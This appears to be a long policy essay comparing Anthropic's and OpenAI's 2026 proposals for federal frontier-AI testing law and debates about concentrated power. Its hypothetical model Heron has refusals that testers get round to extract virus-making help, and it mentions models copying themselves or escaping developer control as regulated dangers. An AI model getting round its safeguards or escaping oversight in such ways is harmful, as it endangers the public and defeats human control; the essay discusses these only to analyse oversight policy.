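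Amodei does favour concentrating power in one group of countries. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. He argues that because AI can help build better AI, whoever leads may pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up, and he doesn't want an authoritarian state to take that lead. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, on the coalition's terms. To people in countries outside the coalition, this would look quite like Altman's picture of a few people doling out the benefits, except that a group of governments would be doling them out.

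If a lead that nobody can close is dangerous for a government to have, it is also dangerous for an AI lab to have, and Anthropic is trying to get one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build the next AI. Anthropic told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. That is a respectable commercial reason, but every other lab could give it too.

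### Claude's constitution and the control of Anthropic

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes how the model should behave. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, the constitution instructs Claude to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even when Anthropic requests them. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Few companies instruct a product to disobey them, so this is decent evidence that Anthropic regards itself as a possible danger.

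Claude's constitution is weaker as a safeguard than as a statement of values. Anthropic wrote it and can rewrite it, and a critique in Lawfare objects that the company keeps ultimate authority while borrowing the prestige of public law. The constitution also does not fully cover some specialised models, which the law review article takes to include those Anthropic supplies to the Department of Defense. Much of the protection also depends on what counts as "illegitimate". If Anthropic became the only supplier of frontier AI by making the best model and outspending everyone else, it might have done nothing illegitimate, and Claude would have no clear reason to refuse to help.

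Anthropic's governance gives investors unusually little power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The trust has five seats, one of them empty in October. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

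The seven co-founders decide most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes. If most of them cannot agree on how to use it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic warns that until then, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

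These arrangements mainly protect the company's mission from its investors. They could, for example, stop a hedge fund from forcing Anthropic to drop an expensive safety test, but they give the public no say. If Anthropic became the only laboratory with frontier AI, four trustees and seven founders would hold most of the formal power over it. That is a small group, and Amodei's main fear about automated weapons was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

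In the January essay he also wrote that the leaders of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. But the special share would let them keep their say even if they gave away 98% of their shares. They can fairly answer that handing control to shareholders would not make the company democratic either.

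### Whether Anthropic's policies would leave fewer laboratories

Amodei's sincerity does not determine what his policies would do. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes an observer who said that the steps a company would take out of real concern for safety "often look exactly like" the steps it would take to entrench its power. The article concludes that people should worry less about Anthropic's reasons and more about who gets to decide. A policy's effects are also easier to examine than the motives behind it.

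Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. He says it uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. He calls the regulator Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicts long waits for testing, which he says would help China. As Sacks describes the disagreement, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

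Amodei replied on X that this was a false choice. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, as courts do when they protect vulnerable people better than a mob would. He also wrote that Anthropic tries hard to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's 2025 safety law, SB 53, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. In an earlier reply to Sacks, reported by 404 Media, Amodei said Anthropic had backed the bill only once it exempted all but the biggest labs. Anthropic also wants tougher tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

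The exemption answers the complaint about start-ups fairly well. It does less for a company just above the threshold that is trying to catch up, but the cost of computing is a much larger problem for such a company, and it keeps out far more newcomers than the cost of safety testing could. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. If testing cost $10 million a year, each year of it would add about 0.0024% to that bill.

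Kahn answers Sacks differently, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000. This is not very reassuring about AI, because restaurants are cheap to open. Rules that closed two restaurants would hardly affect a city, but losing two frontier laboratories could remove a third of the field.

Delay may matter more than cost, and the rules Amodei describes could help challengers by delaying the leader. Suppose the leading laboratory finishes a model in January and testing takes two months. A rival finishes an equally good model in March. By then, a model at that level no longer counts as frontier and needs only a quick check. Both go on sale that month, so the leader loses its two-month head start with customers. However, its engineers could have been using the model since January to build the next one, so the leader would keep most of its internal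 advantage.

### Open models and Chinese rivals

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made a broader accusation in September, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He described Amodei's essay as a case to "stop open source" and to give Anthropic enormous economic and technological power, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

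Anthropic had taken a less drastic position two months earlier. In July the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and reports suggested that Washington might restrict such models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter opposing restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

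In a statement that Anthropic published, Amodei replied that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a laboratory might be able to design a virus quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years.

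He wants compulsory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The same test would probably be much harder for open models to pass. If testers find that a closed model can help someone design a virus, its developer can block questions about viruses, watch for people who get round the block, and withdraw the model if that fails. With those safeguards, the model might pass. An open model with the same problem might never pass, because none of these measures works once people have downloaded it.

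Amodei thinks new training methods may make open models safer, in which case they could stay on the market. If he is wrong, his policy could keep the most capable open models from the public, but it would not affect smaller ones. Palihapitiya's phrase "stop open source" is therefore an exaggeration, though it has some basis.

Two of Anthropic's other proposals would reduce competition more directly. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). He wrote that distillation can bring Chinese laboratories to within a few months of the American frontier. If both policies succeeded, the laboratories behind many of the best open models would fall further behind, and customers would have fewer alternatives to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He argues that an authoritarian state with the best AI could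 dominate others militarily and permanently repress its own people. Even if that argument is convincing, the policies would also benefit his company.

Amodei also argues that open models do little to spread power, because training and running them takes chips, so the advantage moves to whoever has the most. This is true of the very largest uses, but a hospital that runs its own copy of a model on rented machines can keep using it after a dispute with the developer, unlike a customer of Claude. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* describes two weeks in which both Anthropic and the US government restricted what others could do with frontier models, and reports that businesses and governments became more eager to avoid depending on them. Kahn reports that Britain, for instance, began assessing what it would lose without access to American models, partly because the Trump administration had briefly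 restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that discussions of AI safety focus on keeping powerful systems from bad people and neglect who may build them, who benefits and who decides. Amodei's essays discuss those questions, but his policies deal with bad actors in much more detail, and the checks he proposes on Anthropic are mostly ones the company designed itself.

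### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, is willing to believe that Amodei means what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) still thinks Amodei is the wrong person to decide how fast AI should advance. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, and that his proposals would all benefit the company, which could revise them when they became inconvenient.

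Karpf's example is Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators employee-like access inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sit inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the law requires them and the government can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth of what Anthropic's engineers earn would soon apply for jobs there, and that evaluators paid well by the industry's funders would hardly be independent. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

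Karpf goes too far in claiming that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. On the day of Amodei's September essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models. But the record is not entirely clear, because Amodei also supports a body modelled on FINRA, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026). FINRA is a private organisation funded by the American stockbrokers it polices and supervised by a government agency.

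Karpf's point about advantage is stronger. If the government requires every laboratory to do what Anthropic already does, only Anthropic's rivals have to change. Amodei says slowing frontier development hurts the leading companies and helps challengers, and he may also be right. If the leaders all slowed equally, a smaller laboratory could catch up, while Anthropic would keep whatever lead it had over OpenAI and Google.

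The evidence doesn't show that Amodei wants one laboratory to control AI, and he argues against it in much of his writing. He believes that AI naturally concentrates power in the companies with the most computing, and the sums in Anthropic's filing suggest he is right. The exemptions from safety rules that he favours should protect small firms, but his policies could well leave fewer developers of powerful open models, especially in China.

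### The same test for OpenAI

Altman has also opposed control by one company in his writing. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to become cheap and widely available without any person, company or country owning too much of it. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he predicted that AI would shift wealth from workers to the owners of companies and land, and proposed taxing companies and land and paying the proceeds to every adult citizen. Amodei made a similar argument for taxing AI fortunes nearly five years later.

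OpenAI has also published a commitment that could have deliberately reduced the number of competing laboratories. In its 2018 charter, it promised to help a safer rival, in a clause that Amodei fought to protect. If OpenAI had ever acted on that clause, two laboratories would have become something like one just as the technology reached its most powerful stage. The clause bound only OpenAI and left Google and everyone else free to compete, so it fell well short of giving one laboratory control. But it rested on the idea that a single careful project can be better than a race, and that idea was in OpenAI's charter before Anthropic existed.

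OpenAI faces the same computing costs as Anthropic. It signed the open letter on open weights after initially holding back, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman agreed that the industry needed "to pace the frontier". If slowing the frontier would concentrate power, as Palihapitiya believes, then Altman has also endorsed a step that would do so.

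## Anthropic's proposals for a federal testing law

Anthropic replied to Altman that its proposed rules apply only to frontier models, but those proposals changed considerably during 2026. In June the company gave Congress several options for stopping a dangerous model. Its draft bill, which leaked in October, used one of the most cautious of these options. In November Amodei asked for more than either text proposed, including a government power to stop a company from training a model at all.

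Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied the June proposal, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary safety policy, where he thought following a rigid list of requirements could put 95% of the effort into things that hardly mattered.

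Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was strikingly good at finding security flaws in software, convinced him that the risks had arrived. He now wanted Congress to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical tests and the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. He said AI might later resemble nuclear material and need harsher rules, but he did not want Congress to write those yet.

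### The June framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules address four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research. Anthropic included the last because it could make the other three worse.

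Developers would have to test their models for these dangers and publish the results. They would publish a risk report every six months, and a system card (a document on a model's tests, abilities and limits) whenever they released a model that was materially more capable in one of the four areas. They would have 15 days to tell the government about a serious incident, such as the theft of a model. They would also have to protect their models from theft, including by employees.

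Each developer would regularly hire at least one independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models and publish a review. Anthropic admitted that a mature set of such evaluators did not yet exist and warned that companies might look for the most lenient one. To address these problems, it suggested standards for evaluators, possibly licences, money from a common fund, and a government rating system under which highly rated evaluators could be assigned to companies at random.

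Anthropic listed options for giving the government power to block models but did not choose among them. A government agency could act if a developer had skipped an evaluation, hired an unqualified or biased evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. The agency might then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Congress could let the agency impose these penalties itself or require it to seek them in court. As a middle course, Congress could let the agency issue an emergency order that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

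An invented model, Heron, shows how this would work. A company with $2 billion in yearly AI revenue starts training Heron in January, using 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Training ends on 1 April, and the public release is due on 1 July. Once training ends, the company's engineers use Heron to help design its successor. Heron normally refuses to discuss how to make viruses, but testers can get round the refusals, and Heron then gives a novice real help in making a dangerous one.

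Under the June framework, nobody could stop the company from training Heron or using it internally. If Heron were substantially riskier than the models already on sale, the company would have to discuss it in its next six-monthly report. It would publish a system card at launch. The framework requires regular outside evaluation, but an evaluator need not finish before each release, so Heron could go on sale on 1 July with the flaw. Once an evaluator had reported a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency (or a court, if Congress preferred) could delay the company's next model. It could probably restrict Heron too, since help with a deadly virus is among the most extreme cases.

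The long second part of the framework covers what Altman calls resilience. Anthropic wants companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and it wants governments to stockpile respirators for essential workers and fund security engineers at water utilities and regional hospitals. Altman presents resilience as a reason to accept lighter rules, whereas Anthropic wants resilience in addition to the rules.

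### The leaked October draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order blocking the model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

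Independent evaluators would register with the department. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report any imminent risk they found within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft contains no standards or licences for evaluators, who can certify themselves. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

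Heron's developer would therefore choose and pay its own evaluator. A lenient evaluator might decide that the risk was not imminent and report nothing, while a strict one might alert the Commerce Department in June. The department would then have to convince a judge. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) places the court in Washington, DC. The department could easily show that the danger was grave enough, because an engineered virus could injure far more than 50 people, but showing that it was imminent would be harder. If nobody knew of anyone planning to make a virus with Heron, the company's lawyers would argue that the danger was not imminent, and the judge might well agree. Heron would then go on sale on 1 July. The department would probably win if it had evidence that a terrorist group was waiting for the release.

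A spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The court procedure was one of the June options, but other parts of the bill differ from the framework. Under the June framework, the agency could act on a "material" risk of catastrophe, or against a company that had skipped its evaluation or hired a biased evaluator. The October bill requires the risk to be imminent and no longer treats a missing evaluation as a reason to block a model. It also drops most of the safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator.

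The draft also did not meet Anthropic's condition for overriding state law. In June the company had said that Congress should do this only if the federal rules met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework. The October draft left out many of those measures but would still have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic had supported.

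### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill already before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. As Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the bill grew out of a discussion draft that appeared in early June, alongside OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal law.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June opinion article in the Washington Examiner, explains how the two representatives' plan would work. Government-licensed private verifiers would continuously monitor the most powerful models and report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

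Both bills therefore leave the final decision to a judge. They differ mainly in who does the testing and who can go to court. Heron's developer could not hire a verifier that had merely certified itself. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the other bill would let the attorney general of Massachusetts bring the case if the Commerce Department did nothing, perhaps because the president was friendly with the company.

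Hashim finds Anthropic's draft similar to the FRONTIER Act on pre-emption, except that it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. The provisions on automated research are directly relevant to Heron, because its engineers spent three months using it to build a better model.

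### The criticism and Anthropic's answer

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank on AI law, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had described the same problem in June. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve. The draft also falls short of conditions set by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* requires that the government approve any private evaluators, and it limits pre-emption in almost the same words as Anthropic's June framework.

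Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it would require the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but did not mention the harm of failing to block it. The objection is a little unfair, since the judge would already have to decide whether a catastrophe was imminent. But in a close case, this requirement would still give the company's lawyers an extra argument and the government none.

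Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft was an attempt to put the June ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He called the section on pre-emption "not precise enough" and said the company would rewrite it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass a law that does not limit regulation elsewhere.

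Cimino defended the role of the courts by comparing it with emergency orders against dangerous workplaces, though he agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. California's SB 53 uses them to define the dangers a company must plan for and report on. Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may stop a model, which is much more permissive. If a model threatened to cause $900 million of damage to hospital computers but no injuries, a company in California would lose little by preparing for it anyway, but under Anthropic's draft the government could not block the release.

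Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplaces because some AI mistakes may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down and argue about it in court afterwards. He noted that the evaluator, whom the company chooses, might be the government's only source of information about what happened inside the company. In his view, Anthropic worried more about the government using rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them on everyone.

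Anthropic had reasons to worry. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases using criteria it had not specified. An official who can withdraw a model without going to court can also threaten to do so over an unrelated dispute. The emergency order in the June framework would have dealt with both concerns reasonably well. The government could have stopped Heron on the day of the evaluator's report, but would have had to justify the order to a judge soon afterwards. The October draft required the department to go to court before it could stop a model.

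It is unclear how much protection the draft would have given Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that it barred other agencies and officials from suspending a model, but Cimino said it did not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If Cimino is right, the White House might have been able to keep holding back models outside the new procedure. Companies would then have had less protection from arbitrary decisions than Anthropic seems to have wanted, and the public would still have had only a narrow legal route for stopping a dangerous release.

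### The November principles

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave what he called an early outline of frontier AI legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, set out its five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
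2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model. The government can block releases, internal use and training.
3. Evaluators work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
5. When a model reaches certain levels of capability, the company may not train or deploy it further unless safety and security have improved to match.

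The government would need to find an "unacceptable risk to the public", but the risk would not have to be imminent or exceed $1 billion. Amodei wanted a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He also changed his position on pre-emption. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied with the law would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

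Under the proposals, the company would have to assess Heron's risks in January, before training began, and the government could forbid the training if the risks were unacceptable. A second assessment would follow on 1 April, before the engineers started to use the model. They could not use it to improve its successor until 31 May if the wait were 60 days, or 30 June if it were 90. Evaluators would already be inside the company, and licensed testers would look for ways round the model's refusals. Once they found the virus problem, the government could block both the July release and further internal use. Heron could go on sale in September if the company had fixed the flaw by then and the model had passed a new test.

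| | June framework | October draft | FRONTIER Act | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Independent; licences a possibility | Register and certify themselves | Licensed | Government or licensed, plus evaluators inside the company |
| Reason to block | Significant catastrophic risk, or a faulty or missing evaluation | Imminent catastrophe above a set size | Verifier finds the model too dangerous | Unacceptable risk to the public |
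| Who can act | An agency, directly or through a court | Commerce Department, through a court | State or federal attorney general, through a court | The government, by an administrative process |
| What they can stop | Release or later use | Release or later use | Deployment | Training, internal use or release |
| State frontier laws | Stay unless federal law is very strong | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden | Mostly stay |

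The waiting period is the most original of the five ideas. It would remove much of the research lead that a company keeps when tests delay only its releases, but it would slow overall AI progress only modestly. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by upgrading a model in many small steps.

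Lifland supports the power to block models but expects constant arguments over its use, because nobody can yet measure very well how risky a frontier model is. The fifth principle has the same problem, since an official would have to judge whether Heron's safety had improved as much as its abilities, and there is no agreed unit for either. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which an inspector can measure. But a cap would slow a careful company as much as a reckless one, while Amodei's approach would at least reward a company for making its models safer.

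Timing explains some of the difference between October and November. Cimino had said in October that Amodei's newest ideas about slowing the frontier were too recent for Anthropic to have turned them into legal language. That does not explain why the draft left out standards for evaluators, which Anthropic had proposed four months earlier. Anthropic may have been trying to write something that a Republican Congress would pass. By the end of November, Democrats had won both houses and would take control in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought they could push a bill through despite a possibly unfriendly response from the White House. Anthropic had also just spent six weeks under attack from people who usually support it. Either would be reason enough to ask for more. Only the November text sets out what Amodei says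 he wants without trying to fit it into a bill.

### Which models the rules leave out

Anthropic's reply to Altman is accurate. Under the June thresholds, a start-up that earned $100 million a year and spent $400 million on research would be exempt, even if it trained a model as large as Heron. A university that trained a small model for its own students would also be exempt. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The October draft also targeted frontier models, and Parekh reports that the November principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

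The rules would exempt nearly all developers but still affect most users, who get their AI from OpenAI, Google or another very large company that would have to comply. The June threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law, so it probably covers many of these companies' cheaper models as well as their best ones.

Anthropic could have given Altman a better answer by pointing to the dangers that the rules leave out. None of its three texts offers the bargain Altman said he would refuse, one that promised "zero scams". For example, neither the June framework nor the October draft would give the government grounds to block a model that could imitate anyone's voice, even though thieves might use it to rob thousands of people, if the model had no dangerous skill in biology, hacking or AI research and stayed under its developer's control. The dangers that would justify blocking a model under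 the October draft are close to the catastrophes that Altman says the world should refuse to risk.

Anthropic's proposals did not exempt open-weight models. The Trump administration's voluntary review of new models reportedly excluded open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

Foreign models are a larger gap in the framework. A Chinese laboratory could easily exceed the June thresholds, but it does not explain how an American agency would test a model published from Beijing. If Heron were such a model, anyone in the United States could download it the same day. The respirators and DNA screening in the second part of the framework would then matter more than the tests in the first part.

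### Whether any version is licensing

Neither the June framework nor the October draft is a licensing system, because Heron would go on sale if the regulator did nothing. Licensing evaluators would not make their permission necessary for a sale, just as a restaurant does not need permission from its licensed accountant to open. David Sacks's phrase "a DMV for AI" fits the October draft especially badly, because developers could choose and pay their evaluators, which learner drivers cannot do with their examiners.

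The phrase fits Amodei's comparison with aviation better, because certifying airliner designs is licensing in the ordinary sense. His June essay therefore brought to mind a stricter system than the one Anthropic proposed alongside it.

The November principles come closest to creating a licence. The waiting period would automatically prohibit one use of a new model, but the ban would also end automatically unless the agency extended it. The fifth principle could go further, depending on who has to prove that safety has kept up with capability. If Heron's developer had to prove it, the developer would need permission to continue, so Congress would have created a licence even if the law didn't call it one. If the government instead had to prove that safety had fallen behind, the developer could continue until an official objected.

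## What OpenAI has asked governments to do

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI, which was stricter than either of the texts Anthropic gave Congress in 2026. OpenAI gave up that idea within two years. It now supports compulsory government tests of frontier models but does not want the testing agency to be able to block a release. Its sharpest disagreement with Anthropic over federal law is about that power.

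### The licence Altman proposed in 2023

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked him which rules he would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape to other computers. Independent experts would check that models met the standards. He did not want such rules to burden small companies.

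Under this plan, Heron, the hypothetical model that helps novices make a dangerous virus, could not have gone on sale until the agency was satisfied with it.

Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted a barrier against competitors. A month later, Time magazine reported that the company had privately lobbied European officials in 2022 not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. The two requests are compatible, since GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman wanted to license. Together, they would have put heavy rules on future models and few rules on the ones OpenAI had already built.

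### Why he changed his mind

By March 2025 OpenAI, like many other companies, had sent the White House suggestions for the national AI plan that President Trump had requested. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, explained its proposal in an interview published by Insurance Journal (2025). Companies would voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), review their models. In return the government would give them "liability protections", including protection from state rules. A company that stayed out would not have received those benefits, but it would have broken no law.

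Two months later Altman testified in the Senate again, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how a heavy-handed system of prior approval would affect America's position in AI, and Altman said it would be disastrous. He asked for one federal framework with a "light touch", saying he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules.

He gave a reason for the change that June in a live interview with the podcast Hard Fork. The Star's *Takeaways from Hard Fork's interview with OpenAI's Sam Altman* reports that he had become something close to "jaded" about policymakers' ability to keep up with the technology. He still thought "we clearly need something" for the riskiest capabilities, but he wanted it to be adaptable, "not like a law that survives 100 years".

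This is a better argument against writing detailed rules into a statute than against a licensing agency, which can update its standards without waiting for Congress. It also applies to an agency if officials are as slow as legislators, because a slow agency would delay every model. Politics probably mattered as well. In 2023 senators from both parties were asking Altman for ideas, but by June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. OpenAI had also told the White House that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed how narrow the American lead was.

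### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI proposed a full federal system on 2 June 2026 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The blueprint covers only severe dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Companies would assess these dangers, publish their safety procedures, report critical incidents, protect their models from theft, and hire an independent auditor every year. The law would also protect employees who reported safety failures.

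Its main addition to existing state laws is a requirement that developers submit their most capable models to CAISI for testing before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine each model and its safeguards and recommend improvements, but its role would not be "to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

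Suppose the deadline is 60 days and Heron's developer submits the model on 1 May. If CAISI finds the virus problem by the end of June, the developer must publish the finding but may still start selling Heron on 1 July. Publication would be a considerable deterrent, since customers, journalists and the lawyers of any future victims would read the finding. But if CAISI is busy with two other models and doesn't finish, Heron still goes on sale on 1 July and the public learns nothing about the flaw.

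The government would also stop its agencies from using frontier systems that had not "undergone a recognized safety evaluation". As written, this requires an evaluation but no particular result. Heron would therefore qualify, although an agency that had read CAISI's report would presumably choose a different system.

Altman spent that week in Washington arguing against compulsory approval. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that he asked for more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Trump had just signed an executive order asking companies to submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days of testing before full release. Altman wanted developers to keep the decision to release, but Stanciuc goes too far in describing his visit as an effort to keep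 that testing voluntary, because the blueprint would eventually make testing compulsory.

OpenAI opposes giving CAISI a veto because it does not want a "single institutional gatekeeper" and because it thinks developers learn a lot from releasing models in small steps, which an approval process would discourage. It also wanted a civilian agency to do the testing. The White House had put the National Security Agency in charge, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought largely unclassified civilian tests would keep the system from turning into licensing. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes him warning that Trump's secret process might become licensing anyway.

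Ball's warning was sound. In July OpenAI complained about an "undefined federal process", and by August the administration was reportedly blocking releases under criteria it had not stated. A blocking power with published criteria and a right of appeal would also have been better than the secret one, so this supports Anthropic's proposals about as much as it supports OpenAI's.

The lack of a veto fits poorly with OpenAI's wider argument that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI. The blueprint starts from that principle, and Altman repeatedly said much the same over the summer. A government that can only recommend changes to a model has little control over the pace. It could pass an emergency law, but Congress took seven weeks to turn one discussion draft into a bill.

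### Whether the tests could work

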